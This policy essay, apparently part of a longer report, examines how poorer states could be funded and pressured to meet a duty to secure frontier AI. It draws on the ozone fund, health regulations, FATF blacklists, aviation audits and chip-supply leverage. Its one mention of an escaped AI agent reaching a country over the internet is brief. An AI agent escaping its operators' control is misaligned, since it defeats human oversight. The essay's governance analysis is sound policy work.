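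An executive committee of fourteen governments, half of them from developing countries, approves the spending. If it cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each half, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other group. The fund started with $240 million for 1991–1993, and the parties agreed on $965 million for 2024–2026.

The fund's support for national ozone offices is among its smallest spending, but it is the most relevant to a duty to legislate. The fund supports an office inside the government of more than 140 developing countries, including the staff who issue import licences, collect data and answer letters. In 2022 the executive committee raised the minimum for each office to $60,000 a year. In many countries that pays for one or two officials, which matching requests for help with offers under Resolution 1540 does not provide.

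Under Article 5, the protocol also lets a developing country that has taken all practicable steps notify the treaty's secretariat that it cannot comply because the promised finance or technology has not arrived. The parties must then decide what to do, and in the meantime they may not use the non-compliance procedure against it. Under Resolution 1540, a state in the same position can rely only on its unanswered letter and a legal argument about reasonable efforts.

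Article 4 of the protocol also restricts trade with countries outside the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A country that stayed out would lose its suppliers as more producers joined, unless it could show that it was meeting the protocol's limits anyway. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett gives these restrictions much of the credit for the protocol's wide membership, which included every UN member by 2009. The restrictions and the fund operated together for almost the whole period, so it is hard to tell how much either would have achieved alone. China and India joined soon after the fund was created, which suggests that money mattered to the largest holdouts.

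Payment did not guarantee compliance. In 1999 the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its production of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and later work traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. Scientists could detect the violation because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, where anyone can measure it. A stolen model leaves no comparable trace, so an AI fund would have to check the work it paid for by other means, such as the test with a harmless file.

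The trade restrictions are harder to copy than the fund. A supplier group could refuse chips to countries outside an AI treaty, as Scher and colleagues propose. But a duty imposed by the Security Council would bind almost every country, so the restrictions would have to fall on states that failed to comply. Someone would first have to judge which states had failed and whether they could have done better.

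### Deadlines without money

The International Health Regulations set demanding deadlines but came with no such fund. The current version took effect in June 2007 and binds 196 states. It requires each state to build "core capacities" to detect, assess, report and respond to disease outbreaks. These capacities require laboratories, trained staff and working communications. States had five years to build them and could obtain two two-year extensions.

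By November 2014, after the first extension expired, only 64 states had told the World Health Organization (WHO) that they had the required capacities. Another 81 had asked for more time, and 48 had not said what they intended to do. Ebola was then spreading through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, which had all been bound by the same duty for seven years.

The deadline did reveal the problem, but only through governments' reports on themselves. In 2016 WHO introduced the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts visit a country, review its self-assessment with officials and agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each capacity. Evaluations are voluntary, and more than a hundred countries have had one. By comparison, the 1540 Committee registered two new peer reviews between March 2024 and August 2025. Health ministries probably have more to gain from inviting outsiders, since a low score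 helps a minister argue for a bigger budget. It also helps that the visitors are doctors rather than arms control officials.

Najmul Haider and colleagues found in 2020 that the scores did not correlate with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or with early death rates. This is weaker evidence against the evaluations than it may seem, because early death counts were unreliable and rich countries have older populations. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a country with a good score for AI security would act quickly in an emergency.

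Money for building these capacities came late. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, opened in 2022, fifteen years after the regulations took effect. In its first round, applicants asked for more than $2.5 billion and the fund awarded $338 million to projects in 37 countries. If states had five years to meet an AI duty but the fund to help them opened only in the fifteenth year, many would probably request extensions, as they did under the regulations.

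### Deadlines with a model law

States may find a deadline for legislation hard to meet, even though passing a law costs much less than building a laboratory. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to adopt penal laws and to designate a national authority, an office that deals with the treaty's organisation in The Hague. By 2003, six years after the convention entered into force, only about a third of members had laws covering everything the organisation considered essential.

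In October 2003 the members adopted an action plan with a deadline of November 2005 and asked each state to report what it still had to do and when it would do it. The organisation's staff supplied model legislation, commented on drafts and visited capitals, and other members offered lawyers. The number of national authorities rose quickly, but the share of members with full legislation was still about a third at the deadline and a little under half by 2008. More than four in five members now have at least part of the required law.

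The plan did better than the unchanged share suggests, because around twenty states had joined the convention in the meantime, most of them without a law in place. A minister can designate an office by signing a letter, but a bill has to compete for parliamentary time with the budget and current issues, so a two-year deadline is reasonable for designating an office but optimistic for passing a law.

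An AI resolution could use that difference by requiring each state to name a contact point within 90 days and giving it three years to pass the statute. If both had the same deadline, governments would learn that the deadlines don't matter.

The model law also had the advantage of referring to the treaty's lists of chemicals, which members did not amend until 2019. A model AI statute would need a list that changes far more often, so it should let a minister update the list by order, without going back to parliament. The minister's power should cover only the list, since a power to rewrite the offences could be abused.

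Countries also need to adapt a model law to their own legal systems. The 1540 Committee recently agreed to give states examples of laws from different regions and legal traditions, but this was still a pilot project in 2025, 21 years after the resolution. Such examples could have helped drafters as early as 2005, for instance in countries with French-style criminal law.

### Help to use AI and help to control it

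No comparable fund appears to exist for securing frontier AI. Most of the international help on offer in 2026 is for using it.

The UN has discussed the largest sum. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by an advisory body to the Secretary-General, recommended a global fund for AI. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted that September, asked him for options for voluntary financing. In February 2026 Guterres told a summit in India that he wanted $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power. Developing countries have asked for these, but the money would not pay for investigators or inspectors.

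China announced an action plan for AI capacity-building in September 2024 and promised ten training courses for developing countries by the end of 2025. It also set up a group of states at the UN with Zambia to promote capacity-building. The plan mentions safety and governance but gives more space to infrastructure, industry and education. In July 2025, a US executive order created a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, which include hardware, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The security measures could help a buyer protect its own system, but a vendor's package will not give the buyer's government an independent inspector.

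One scheme comes closer to providing help with control. In 2023 Britain, Canada and other partners announced an £80 million programme on AI in Africa, whose aims included helping at least ten countries write regulatory frameworks. But these frameworks were to cover AI in general, and rules on matters such as biased lending software do little to protect model weights.

The network of AI security institutes has the relevant technical skill. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network has no fund for governments that lack a testing body. Kenya is the only African member. Membership is useful to Kenya and could make it a natural host for a regional laboratory if someone funded it.

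Help to use AI enables an official to forecast harvests or translate school books with a model, while help to control AI enables her to have a server cut off the same day. Some training serves both purposes, since an engineer who has run a cluster knows what an inspector should look for. But better harvests benefit her own country, while preventing the theft of a model mostly protects people abroad. A poor government will sensibly spend its own money on harvests, so foreigners have to pay for much of the security.

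Helping states use AI can also give them more to secure. If the proposed UN fund reached its target and spent $1 billion on chips at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, about $31,000 each, it could buy about 32,000. Split among fifty countries, each would get about 640, which is forty times the size at which their draft treaty would require a state to register a cluster. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model but more than enough to run a stolen one. Any fund that provides chips should therefore also pay for people to secure them.

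### A package for a host state

A country of modest means that is about to approve its first large AI data centre may have courts, a cybercrime unit and reliable electricity, but nobody in government who has ever inspected a cluster. It could get most of what it lacks from outside.

The first item is a model statute, short enough for a small ministry to understand. It would put the host state's duties into law and let a named official order a temporary cutoff, which a judge would have to confirm within a few days. Without the judge's review, an official could use this power to silence a newspaper that rents space on the same machines.

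The second is a regional team of inspectors. Ten engineers could serve fifteen countries, visiting each data centre once or twice a year and answering calls in between. Each country would then need to employ only one official with the legal power to enter data centres, and a deputy. The governments would have to agree beforehand on who may see the operators' secrets, because the inspectors could leak them to any of the fifteen.

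The third is access to test results from the institutes in developer states. A host state needs the model's name, the security level its weights require, the date the result expires, and some way to recognise the file. It doesn't need to know how testers got the model to help with a pathogen. If American and Chinese testers disagreed, the host state could apply the stricter security level for the time being.

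Nobody has published a budget for such a package, so existing programmes have to serve as a guide.

| Part of the package | Comparator | Rough yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| National official and deputy | Minimum for an ozone office under the Multilateral Fund | $60,000 per state |
| Regional team of ten | The American testing body CAISI, at about $350,000 per member of staff | $3.5 million, or about $230,000 for each of fifteen states |
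| Test results | CAISI's proposed budget of $84 million, which the developer state would pay anyway | Little extra |

The CAISI figure is the average yearly funding in Rasser's account divided by the number of staff. It is crude because staff numbers have probably changed and salaries are lower in most countries. The $60,000 is a minimum, and a host state with several data centres would need more. On these numbers, assisting all fifteen states would cost about $4.4 million a year, around 1.4% of the Multilateral Fund's yearly funding. Drafting the model statute would add a one-off cost. Even if the true cost were five times this estimate, money would not be the main obstacle.

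Most of the money need not come from donors. Nuclear regulators commonly charge fees to the companies they license, and a host state could do the same with a data centre's operator. Foreign money matters most before the data centre opens, when there is no operator to charge but the country already needs a law and a trained official. It also matters in countries that will never have a large data centre but still need a contact point and a prosecutor.

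### Objections to this kind of help

Donors tend to choose the assistance they pay for. A donor with a customs academy will offer customs courses, and a small government that needs a prosecutor may accept them because they are free. For AI, the main donors would also be the states whose companies sell the chips and models. An American or Chinese adviser might recommend, perhaps sincerely, rules that suit their own country's cloud companies.

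Adopting the Multilateral Fund's voting rule would reduce this problem, as would publishing a list of what the fund can pay for. But the list should not simply follow what recipients want, because many of them would prefer to spend a security fund on computing power. It would be better to fund work that benefits both donors and recipients. The 1540 Committee suggests building its projects into wider programmes on border control, transport security and public health. Similarly, an investigator who can preserve the contents of a server will mostly use that skill against fraud and blackmail, which gives her own government a reason to keep employing her.

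A second complaint is that people leave once they have been trained. The 1540 Committee's records show that 42 states named or updated their points of contact in 2024, nine of which had never named one before. The other 33 are about a fifth of all states with a contact, which suggests how often contacts change. Real turnover may be lower, because some states may have changed only a telephone number and the committee had been asking for updates. The committee held no regional courses for contacts for four years because of the pandemic. It ran two in 2024, and UNODA's *1540er* (2026) records another in Panama in December 2025.

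If a fifth of trained officials leave each year, the chance that a given official is still in post after three years is 0.8³, or about 51%. If a state trains four officials and their departures are independent, the chance that at least one remains is 1 − 0.49⁴, or about 94%. A small country cannot spare four people for this work, but a regional team can have ten. Turnover is therefore a good reason to pool staff and to pay for salaries as well as courses. AI engineers may leave faster than diplomats, because the companies they inspect can offer them several times the pay. When an inspector goes to work for a data centre, the operator gains someone who knows the rules, but the state would be wise to bar her from dealing with her old office for a year.

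The most serious worry is that security training will spread dangerous skills. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that peaceful nuclear cooperation made countries more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, partly because it gave them relevant knowledge. His evidence concerns the supply of nuclear technology, so it applies better to a programme that provides chips and model expertise than to one that teaches officials to check a register. Teaching officials to draft statutes or count chips gives them almost no dangerous skills. Teaching them to test models is riskier, because someone who learns to test whether a model will help make a pathogen also learns a good deal about how to get that help.

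A fund could keep the dangerous part of testing in a few institutes and share only the results, but poorer countries would then depend more on other governments' judgment.

Donors cannot withhold digital forensics in the same way, because every state needs some of it. The tools that recover a stolen model from a seized drive can also recover a journalist's list of sources, and some governments would ask for the training for that purpose. Donors could require a court order for each search and stop funding if police ignored the rule, but the police would keep the skills they had learned. In such a country it may be better for the regional laboratory to keep the equipment and examine drives case by case, even though this would delay the investigation of a stolen model by some hours.

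## Enforcement against states that do not comply

Some governments will turn down free help, or accept it and still not apply the law. Whether a duty to secure frontier AI needs penalties depends a good deal on how many governments do this. Treaty scholars have argued about this since the early 1990s.

### Whether states break rules by choice

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that governments seldom decide to break a treaty after weighing what they would gain and lose. In most apparent breaches, they argued, the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the required changes take years, so a state that is still making them may appear to be defying the treaty.

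Their evidence is mostly examples. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members were fully reporting their yearly use of CFCs, and an expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states failed too. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, which presumably had as much will and ability to control exports as any state.

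Chayes and Chayes saw little use for sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and may not work. They preferred help and discussion, and thought a treaty needed only an acceptable level of compliance, much as police mostly tolerate drivers on American highways averaging perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit. But they thought it fair to hold a state accountable for failing to take the formal legislative steps. On that view, the country with twelve lawyers would be held accountable if it didn't pass the required statute, but could expect patience if it missed a shipment.

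Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states generally comply with treaties but denied that this makes penalties unnecessary. They imagined a school board member who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75% and concludes that rehearsals are useless because the orchestra makes no more mistakes at concerts than one in a district that made no cuts. The orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, governments choose which treaties to sign, and may sign mainly those that require little more than they would have done anyway.

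They defined the "depth" of an agreement as how far it moves a state from what it would otherwise have done, and used a model of two trading countries to show why deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Both countries start with tariffs of 100%. If they agree to cut them by 5%, a country gains so little by cheating that two periods of retaliation are enough to deter it. Deeper cuts raise the gain from cheating faster than the gain from cooperating, so retaliation has to last longer. On the model's assumptions, even the threat of returning permanently to the old tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

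Downs and colleagues pointed to two real cases: world trade rules, where governments made retaliation easier to authorise as they took on deeper commitments, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. Lack of capacity does not explain why two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons when the treaty's limit for converted ships was 33,000, or why a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than Japan had announced.

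Later evidence only partly supports either side. Across a set of environmental agreements, depth and enforcement had a correlation of 0.74, as Downs would expect, although governments may write penalties into the treaties they care most about. A 1999 protocol on air pollution gives the Chayes account little support. Its text was clear, its parties had enough time, and those with more political capacity did not comply better. But most parties were European states with working ministries, so the protocol is a poor test of compliance in countries with hardly any officials.

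Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks which states would have to give something up to comply with an AI duty. The duty is shallow for a country without data centres, which loses no business by complying, so if it fails to comply, the likely reason is incapacity or inattention. The duty is deep for a host state that attracts companies with light supervision, and deeper still for a developer state. For these states, the argument by Downs and colleagues seems the better guide.

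Both sides were writing about treaties that states choose to join, not duties that the Security Council imposes. One reason Chayes and Chayes gave for expecting compliance is that states negotiate their treaties and can stay out of those that don't suit them. The orchestra in the other argument likewise picks its own music. Governments have no such choice under a Council resolution, so good compliance with treaties is weak evidence that states would comply with a duty the Council imposes.

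### A simple model

An able state will comply if what it gains by complying is at least as large as what it costs:

b + a + qP ≥ c

Here b is the state's own benefit, a is the assistance it receives for complying, P is the penalty for not complying, q is the chance that it is imposed, and c is the cost of complying, including lost business. A state that lacks the staff or skills cannot comply, whatever the sum is.

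The numbers below are invented and are in millions of dollars a year. The first two states face a 25% chance of a $20 million penalty, while the developer state faces a 1% chance of a $1 billion penalty.

| Invented state | Benefit | Assistance | Expected penalty | Total | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 | 10 | Could comply but doesn't |
| Poor state with no investigator | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | 5.1 | 0.5 | Wants to comply but can't |
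| Developer state | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 500 | Could comply but doesn't |

If the chance of a penalty rises from 25% to 50%, the host state's total incentive to comply reaches $13 million a year and it complies. The poor state already has ten times the incentive it needs, but it lacks the capacity to comply. Raising its penalty tenfold, to $200 million, would bring its total incentive to $50.1 million a year and its expected loss from $5 million a year to $50 million, but it still could not comply. If a donor instead gave it $0.5 million a year, enough to employ an investigator, it could. The assistance and its own benefit from complying would total $0.6 million a year, enough for it to comply even without a penalty.

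The model treats a state's ability to comply as fixed, which is true over a month but not over ten years. A government that has money but no inspectors can hire some, and a penalty may persuade it to. Here, a state counts as unable to comply only if it could not build the capacity with its own money in the time allowed.

A penalty gives a state reason to comply only to the extent that complying avoids it. If the host state faces a 25% chance of sanctions when it disobeys and a 20% chance even when it obeys, because a powerful country dislikes it for other reasons, complying saves it only 5% of $20 million, or $1 million. Its total falls to 4. Iran, for example, accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. It kept to the limits at first, but gradually stopped after the United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, according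 to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024).

Whoever imposes penalties must also distinguish states that can't comply from states that won't. Suppose that 100 states fail to comply, 60 of them unable and 40 unwilling, and that reviewers judge each case correctly 80% of the time. They would penalise 32 unwilling states and 12 unable ones, so 27% of the penalties would fall on governments that could not have avoided them. Offering help would make these judgements more accurate, because a government that turns down a free inspector, or accepts one and then refuses them entry, has shown fairly clearly that inability isn't the problem.

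### No automatic penalty

Resolution 1540 sets no penalty for a breach. In paragraph 11 the Council only "expresses its intention" to monitor implementation and to take any further decisions that may be needed. A sanction would therefore require a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. The Council has sanctioned North Korea and Iran over their own weapons programmes, but it doesn't appear to have punished any state merely for lacking the laws that Resolution 1540 requires, so q in the model has been close to zero for 22 years.

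Stronger monitoring bodies also depend on the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues explain that the International Atomic Energy Agency can't penalise a state and has to report the case to the Council instead. The international system does little to a great power that stops cooperating. Russia halted American inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. The United States responded that June by revoking the visas of Russian inspectors, although inspections had already stopped.

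Automatic sanctions would avoid the second vote, but they would also punish every state that missed a deadline, including the poor state in the table. No permanent member is likely to accept a mechanism it couldn't stop. Two other systems have put more pressure on governments without the Council by making access to a market depend on the quality of a country's controls.

### The Financial Action Task Force

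The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has about forty members, but through regional bodies its forty recommendations cover some 200 countries and territories. Teams of officials from other countries evaluate each country or territory. If the result is bad enough, the country normally has a year to improve before FATF puts it on a "grey list" with an agreed plan to fix the problems. The worst cases go on a "black list", which in 2025 held only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

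FATF's recommendations are not law, and it cannot fine anyone. But about a month after the Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, FATF added standards on terrorist financing, the first of which was to carry out that resolution. Countries that failed to do so then risked being put on FATF's lists, a penalty the Council had not provided. Chip suppliers could do something similar for AI by making a Council resolution's requirements conditions of sale.

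Morse (2019) argues in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* that FATF's lists work through banks and investors. They see a listed country as risky and restrict its access to capital, and its government changes the law to regain that access. In her statistical tests, listed countries were more likely to bring their laws on terrorist financing up to the standard. But FATF doesn't choose countries at random. It looks for weak laws and a financial sector large enough to matter, and countries with such a sector also have more reason to respond.

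It is less certain that investors leave. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, call the evidence that investors respond this way "mixed at best" and say that most research relies on anecdotes. Both papers could be partly right, because a finance minister who expects investors to leave may change the law before any of them do. A penalty that works through fear takes little effort to enforce, but it could weaken if enough countries find that listing does them little harm.

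There is less doubt that poor countries adopted the rules. Jason Sharman, in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008), found that developing states took on costly controls against money laundering with little sign that they would benefit. He attributed this to blacklisting, the example of respectable countries, and competition with one another for business. FATF calculated that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws by 2022, up from 36% ten years earlier, but it rated their effectiveness much lower. Transaction data from cryptocurrency exchanges suggest that countries enforce the newer rules very unevenly and that official evaluations are a poor measure of enforcement.

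The lists have also put the most pressure on small countries. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms around the world that set up companies, asking each for a company whose owner nobody could identify. Many tax havens had been through years of blacklisting, and firms there followed the identification rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. FATF's evaluators gave the United States the lowest possible grade on company ownership in 2016, but FATF did not put it on the grey list.

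### Aviation audits

In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration began to assess foreign governments' safety oversight. It checks whether a country's regulator, rather than its airlines, has the laws, trained inspectors and licensing procedures that international standards require. This is very close to checking whether a state has met a duty to legislate.

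If a regulator falls short, its country drops to Category 2. The country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States under closer inspection, but they can't add new ones, and American airlines can't sell seats on the foreign airlines' planes under American flight numbers. The 1944 Chicago Convention supports this, since it obliges states to recognise another country's certificates only if that country meets the minimum standards.

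India dropped to Category 2 in January 2014, largely because it had too few qualified inspectors. It hired dozens and recovered its rating in April 2015. A penalty can create capacity in a case like this, because India had the money and the pilots but had been paying too little to attract them as inspectors. The Philippines took about six years to recover and Thailand more than nine. Their airlines lost opportunities throughout, including well-run airlines that could do nothing about the regulator.

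The European Union deals with that problem more carefully. It banned every Indonesian airline in July 2007, but two years later it readmitted four, including the national carrier Garuda, after checking them individually. It lifted the ban on the last Indonesian airlines in 2018. An enforcement system for AI could copy this by letting a secure data centre buy chips even if its country's government had not yet trained an inspector.

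Unlike a fine, a limit on flights protects people even if the foreign government never improves its oversight, because fewer passengers travel on poorly supervised planes. Where possible, penalties for AI should also reduce the danger directly. Refusing chips for a large data centre that nobody can inspect is therefore a better penalty than blocking a country's coffee exports.

Aviation also shows what other countries can do when a dangerous product comes from the country that rates everyone else's safety oversight. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, after American regulators had certified a control system that could push the nose down on faulty data. No one downgraded the United States to Category 2, but China, the European Union and many others grounded the plane before the Americans did, and European regulators later insisted on reviewing it themselves.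 A government that distrusts American or Chinese supervision of AI could likewise keep a particular model out of its market. This would protect the country less than grounding a plane does, because a stolen model or an escaped agent could still reach it over the internet.

### Chips, cloud services and models as leverage

Access to chips, rented computing and the models themselves is the closest equivalent in AI to a bank account or a landing slot.

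| What a supplier can withhold | Who can withhold it | How soon the state feels it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | The United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and China for its own chips | Over several years | Installed chips keep working, and smugglers can bring in more |
| Cloud services | Mostly American companies, and some Chinese ones | Within hours | Innocent customers lose service first |
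| Closed models | The developer and its government | Within hours | Open-weight models may be good enough |

Besides the Taiwanese factories, the chip supply depends on only a few companies. Scher and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need. Their agreement would use this supply to press states to join, and they would also consider cutting outsiders off from members' AI models.

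Cutting off chip supplies could work quite well against a host state, because its data centres are worth billions, they need new chips every few years, and their owners can complain to ministers. But the pressure would build slowly. If a data centre replaces a quarter of its chips each year, it still has three-quarters of them a year after supplies stop. Cutting off cloud services is faster, but it would interrupt hospitals and payroll systems as well as the few customers it was aimed at. The restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 was just as fast, and the company ended up switching the models off for everyone.

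The leverage also depends on suppliers acting together. If the United States refuses chips to a host state and a Chinese company replaces them, the data centre changes supplier and may end up under laxer supervision. Chinese chips are still scarcer and mostly less capable, so for now losing American chips would still do harm. But the United States and China would each be tempted to excuse violations by friendly states, and a host state that could threaten to switch suppliers would see the expected penalty as small.

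A state with no data centres has little to lose from a ban on chips. If its schools and clinics use foreign models, cutting off access would hurt them without giving the state the investigators it needs to comply.

The threat of withholding chips is even weaker against developer states. The United States controls most of the supply, so nobody can plausibly threaten to withhold American chips from it. The Netherlands and Taiwan hold parts of the supply chain that American companies can't replace soon, but both depend on the United States for their defence. China is already under American export controls, which Washington imposed largely for military and commercial reasons. Threatening to impose them for poor AI security would therefore add little, and a promise to lift them in return for better security would have to overcome those original reasons.

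Customers have more influence over AI companies than over those companies' governments. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models, whatever their own governments require. But this kind of pressure doesn't work on a secret government project, which has no customers.

### Protective actions

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes further than any system described so far. A party that suspects another of a violation can demand an explanation within five days. It can also ask for an inspection, and the suspected state must give access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "protective actions".

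These include sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party could take them against any state or group, inside or outside the agreement, on credible evidence that it was developing superintelligence or was about to. The draft allows them only as a last resort, except in emergencies, and requires them to be necessary and proportionate. They can't serve as an excuse to take territory or change a government. The attacker must publish what it is targeting and what would make it stop. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

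Scher and colleagues argue that governments would consider such attacks anyway, as the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 suggest, and that explicit rules deter better and leave less room for abuse. The first claim is plausible, but the legal argument is much weaker. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model isn't an armed attack, and many governments deny that a state may strike first even when an attack is imminent. Parties could agree not to complain about strikes on one another, but their agreement could not remove a non-party's right under the Charter to be free from attack.

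The review would also offer little protection. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and a challenge inspection needs consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. If one of them bombed a data centre in a third country, it would take part in judging its own action. Neither could safely attack the other, since both have nuclear weapons, so in practice only other states would be exposed to protective actions.

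A state can't easily escape enforcement by leaving the agreement. It must give twelve months' notice and hand over its large clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them unusable, and it can still be attacked afterwards if it resumes the work. Scher and colleagues worry about the precedent of North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons in spite of sanctions. They mention less violent safeguards, such as switches that would let the United States and China disable each other's clusters, or placing important data centres in third countries. But a rival could use such a switch to stop much of a country's economy during an unrelated dispute, and a thief might find out how to use it.

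A universal duty to legislate should not be enforced by force. The draft treats superintelligence as a threat to everyone's life, and if that is right, force against a large training run can at least be debated. A missing statute or an untrained customs officer poses no comparable threat. Force is also a bad way to deal with stolen weights, since destroying a server does not destroy copies held elsewhere.

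### What penalties cost weak states

Even sanctions that involve no force can do a lot of damage, some of it unintended. As supervision against money laundering tightened, many banks decided that customers in small or risky countries were not worth the trouble of checking. The number of links between banks for cross-border payments fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Trade finance, the short-term credit that pays for goods in transit, became harder to get, which hurt exporters in developing countries. In Britain, Barclays moved in 2013 to close the accounts of money-transfer firms that Somali families relied on. Those families had no influence over Somalia's financial controls, and for much of that period Somalia hardly had a government able to introduce any.

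Cloud companies would face the same temptation. Checking ten thousand customers in a country of little strategic interest costs money, while blocking the country costs almost nothing. A supplier that fears a large fine for serving one thief will block more customers than the rule requires, and a poor country's universities and software firms would be among the first to lose access.

In October 2024, FATF announced that it would focus on its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in financial assets. It would leave the least developed countries alone unless they posed a significant risk, and would normally give those it did examine two years to improve instead of one. It expected about half as many low-capacity countries to end up on its lists. The reform is sensible, but it came 24 years after the first blacklist, and it is too early to judge its results.

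The Security Council was also slow. It took until December 2022 to adopt a general exemption that lets aid agencies make the payments they need despite UN asset freezes. An AI resolution could include its exemptions from the start. It could keep existing medical and public services running, restrict only new large clusters, and end the restriction as soon as an outside inspector confirms the repair. A state could also suspend the penalty by showing that it had asked for help and received none.

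### Laws turned against dissidents

A state can also go too far in complying. Resolution 1373 did not define terrorism. *In the Name of Security* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) counted more than 140 countries that had passed or revised counterterrorism laws since September 2001. Many of the laws were broad enough to cover strikes, protests or journalism.

Ethiopia adopted an anti-terrorism law of this kind in 2009. In 2012 a court used it to sentence the journalist Eskinder Nega to 18 years in prison, after he had criticised the arrest of other journalists and written about the uprisings in the Arab world. The prime minister, Meles Zenawi, defended the law in parliament, saying its drafters had copied it word for word from the best American and European models. The Council is not to blame for all of this, since the same government had jailed Eskinder on treason charges in 2005, before it had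 any such law. But the new law made prosecutions like his look more respectable, because foreign governments that had asked every state to prosecute terrorists found it awkward to object when Ethiopia said it was doing so.

Turkey's case is closer to Resolution 1540. In December 2020, as a FATF deadline approached, its parliament passed a law on preventing the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Much of the law concerned other matters. It let the interior minister suspend charity officers who had been charged with terrorism but not yet convicted, and it widened inspections of associations in a country where prosecutors often bring such charges against critics. FATF put Turkey on its grey list the following year for other shortcomings, and told it to supervise charities according to their actual risk. FATF took Turkey off the list in June 2024, when the law was still in force.

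The Council's safeguards came late and have a mixed record. In January 2002 the first chair of the committee that monitors Resolution 1373, the British ambassador Jeremy Greenstock, said that checking states' human rights performance was outside its mandate. A year later the Council declared that measures against terrorism must comply with human rights law. It did not describe the kind of terrorist acts it had in mind until October 2004, three years after it had ordered states to punish them. By then many states had long since written their own definitions. In 2005 the UN appointed an independent expert on human rights and counter-terrorism. In 2019 Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, then the expert, reported that about two-thirds of the relevant letters the office had sent to governments concerned the use of security measures against civil society. The letters gave some victims publicity, but governments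 did not have to act on them.

One safeguard that has clearly changed outcomes is the ombudsperson who, since 2010, has examined requests for removal from the Council's list of Al-Qaida suspects. The ombudsperson reviews the evidence and recommends keeping or removing the name. Since 2011, a name recommended for removal comes off unless every member of the sanctions committee, or the Council itself, decides to keep it. Most completed requests have ended in removal. But the office covers only that list and its successor, was vacant for almost a year after August 2017, and cannot help a journalist whom a national court has convicted.

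FATF's experience with charities suggests that the wording of a standard matters too. Its standard once called non-profit organisations "particularly vulnerable" to abuse by terrorists, and governments cited the standard when they restricted these organisations. FATF dropped the phrase in 2016 and in 2023 warned more plainly against excessive controls. By then many of the restrictive laws had already been passed, and countries rarely repeal a law because the standard behind it has changed.

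Governments could stretch the term "dangerous model" as widely as they have stretched "terrorism". A government could charge an opposition group with possessing a dangerous model because the group had used a downloaded model to search leaked documents. The resolution itself should define the offences and require prosecutors to prove both that the model was on the agreed list and that the accused knew it was stolen. A state should also have to report each prosecution and each server it cuts off, with the reasons, to someone outside its own police. If a government used the law against its critics, donors could withdraw police equipment and training, and suppliers could refuse to provide the chips and software it used to do so, although neither step would free the people already imprisoned.
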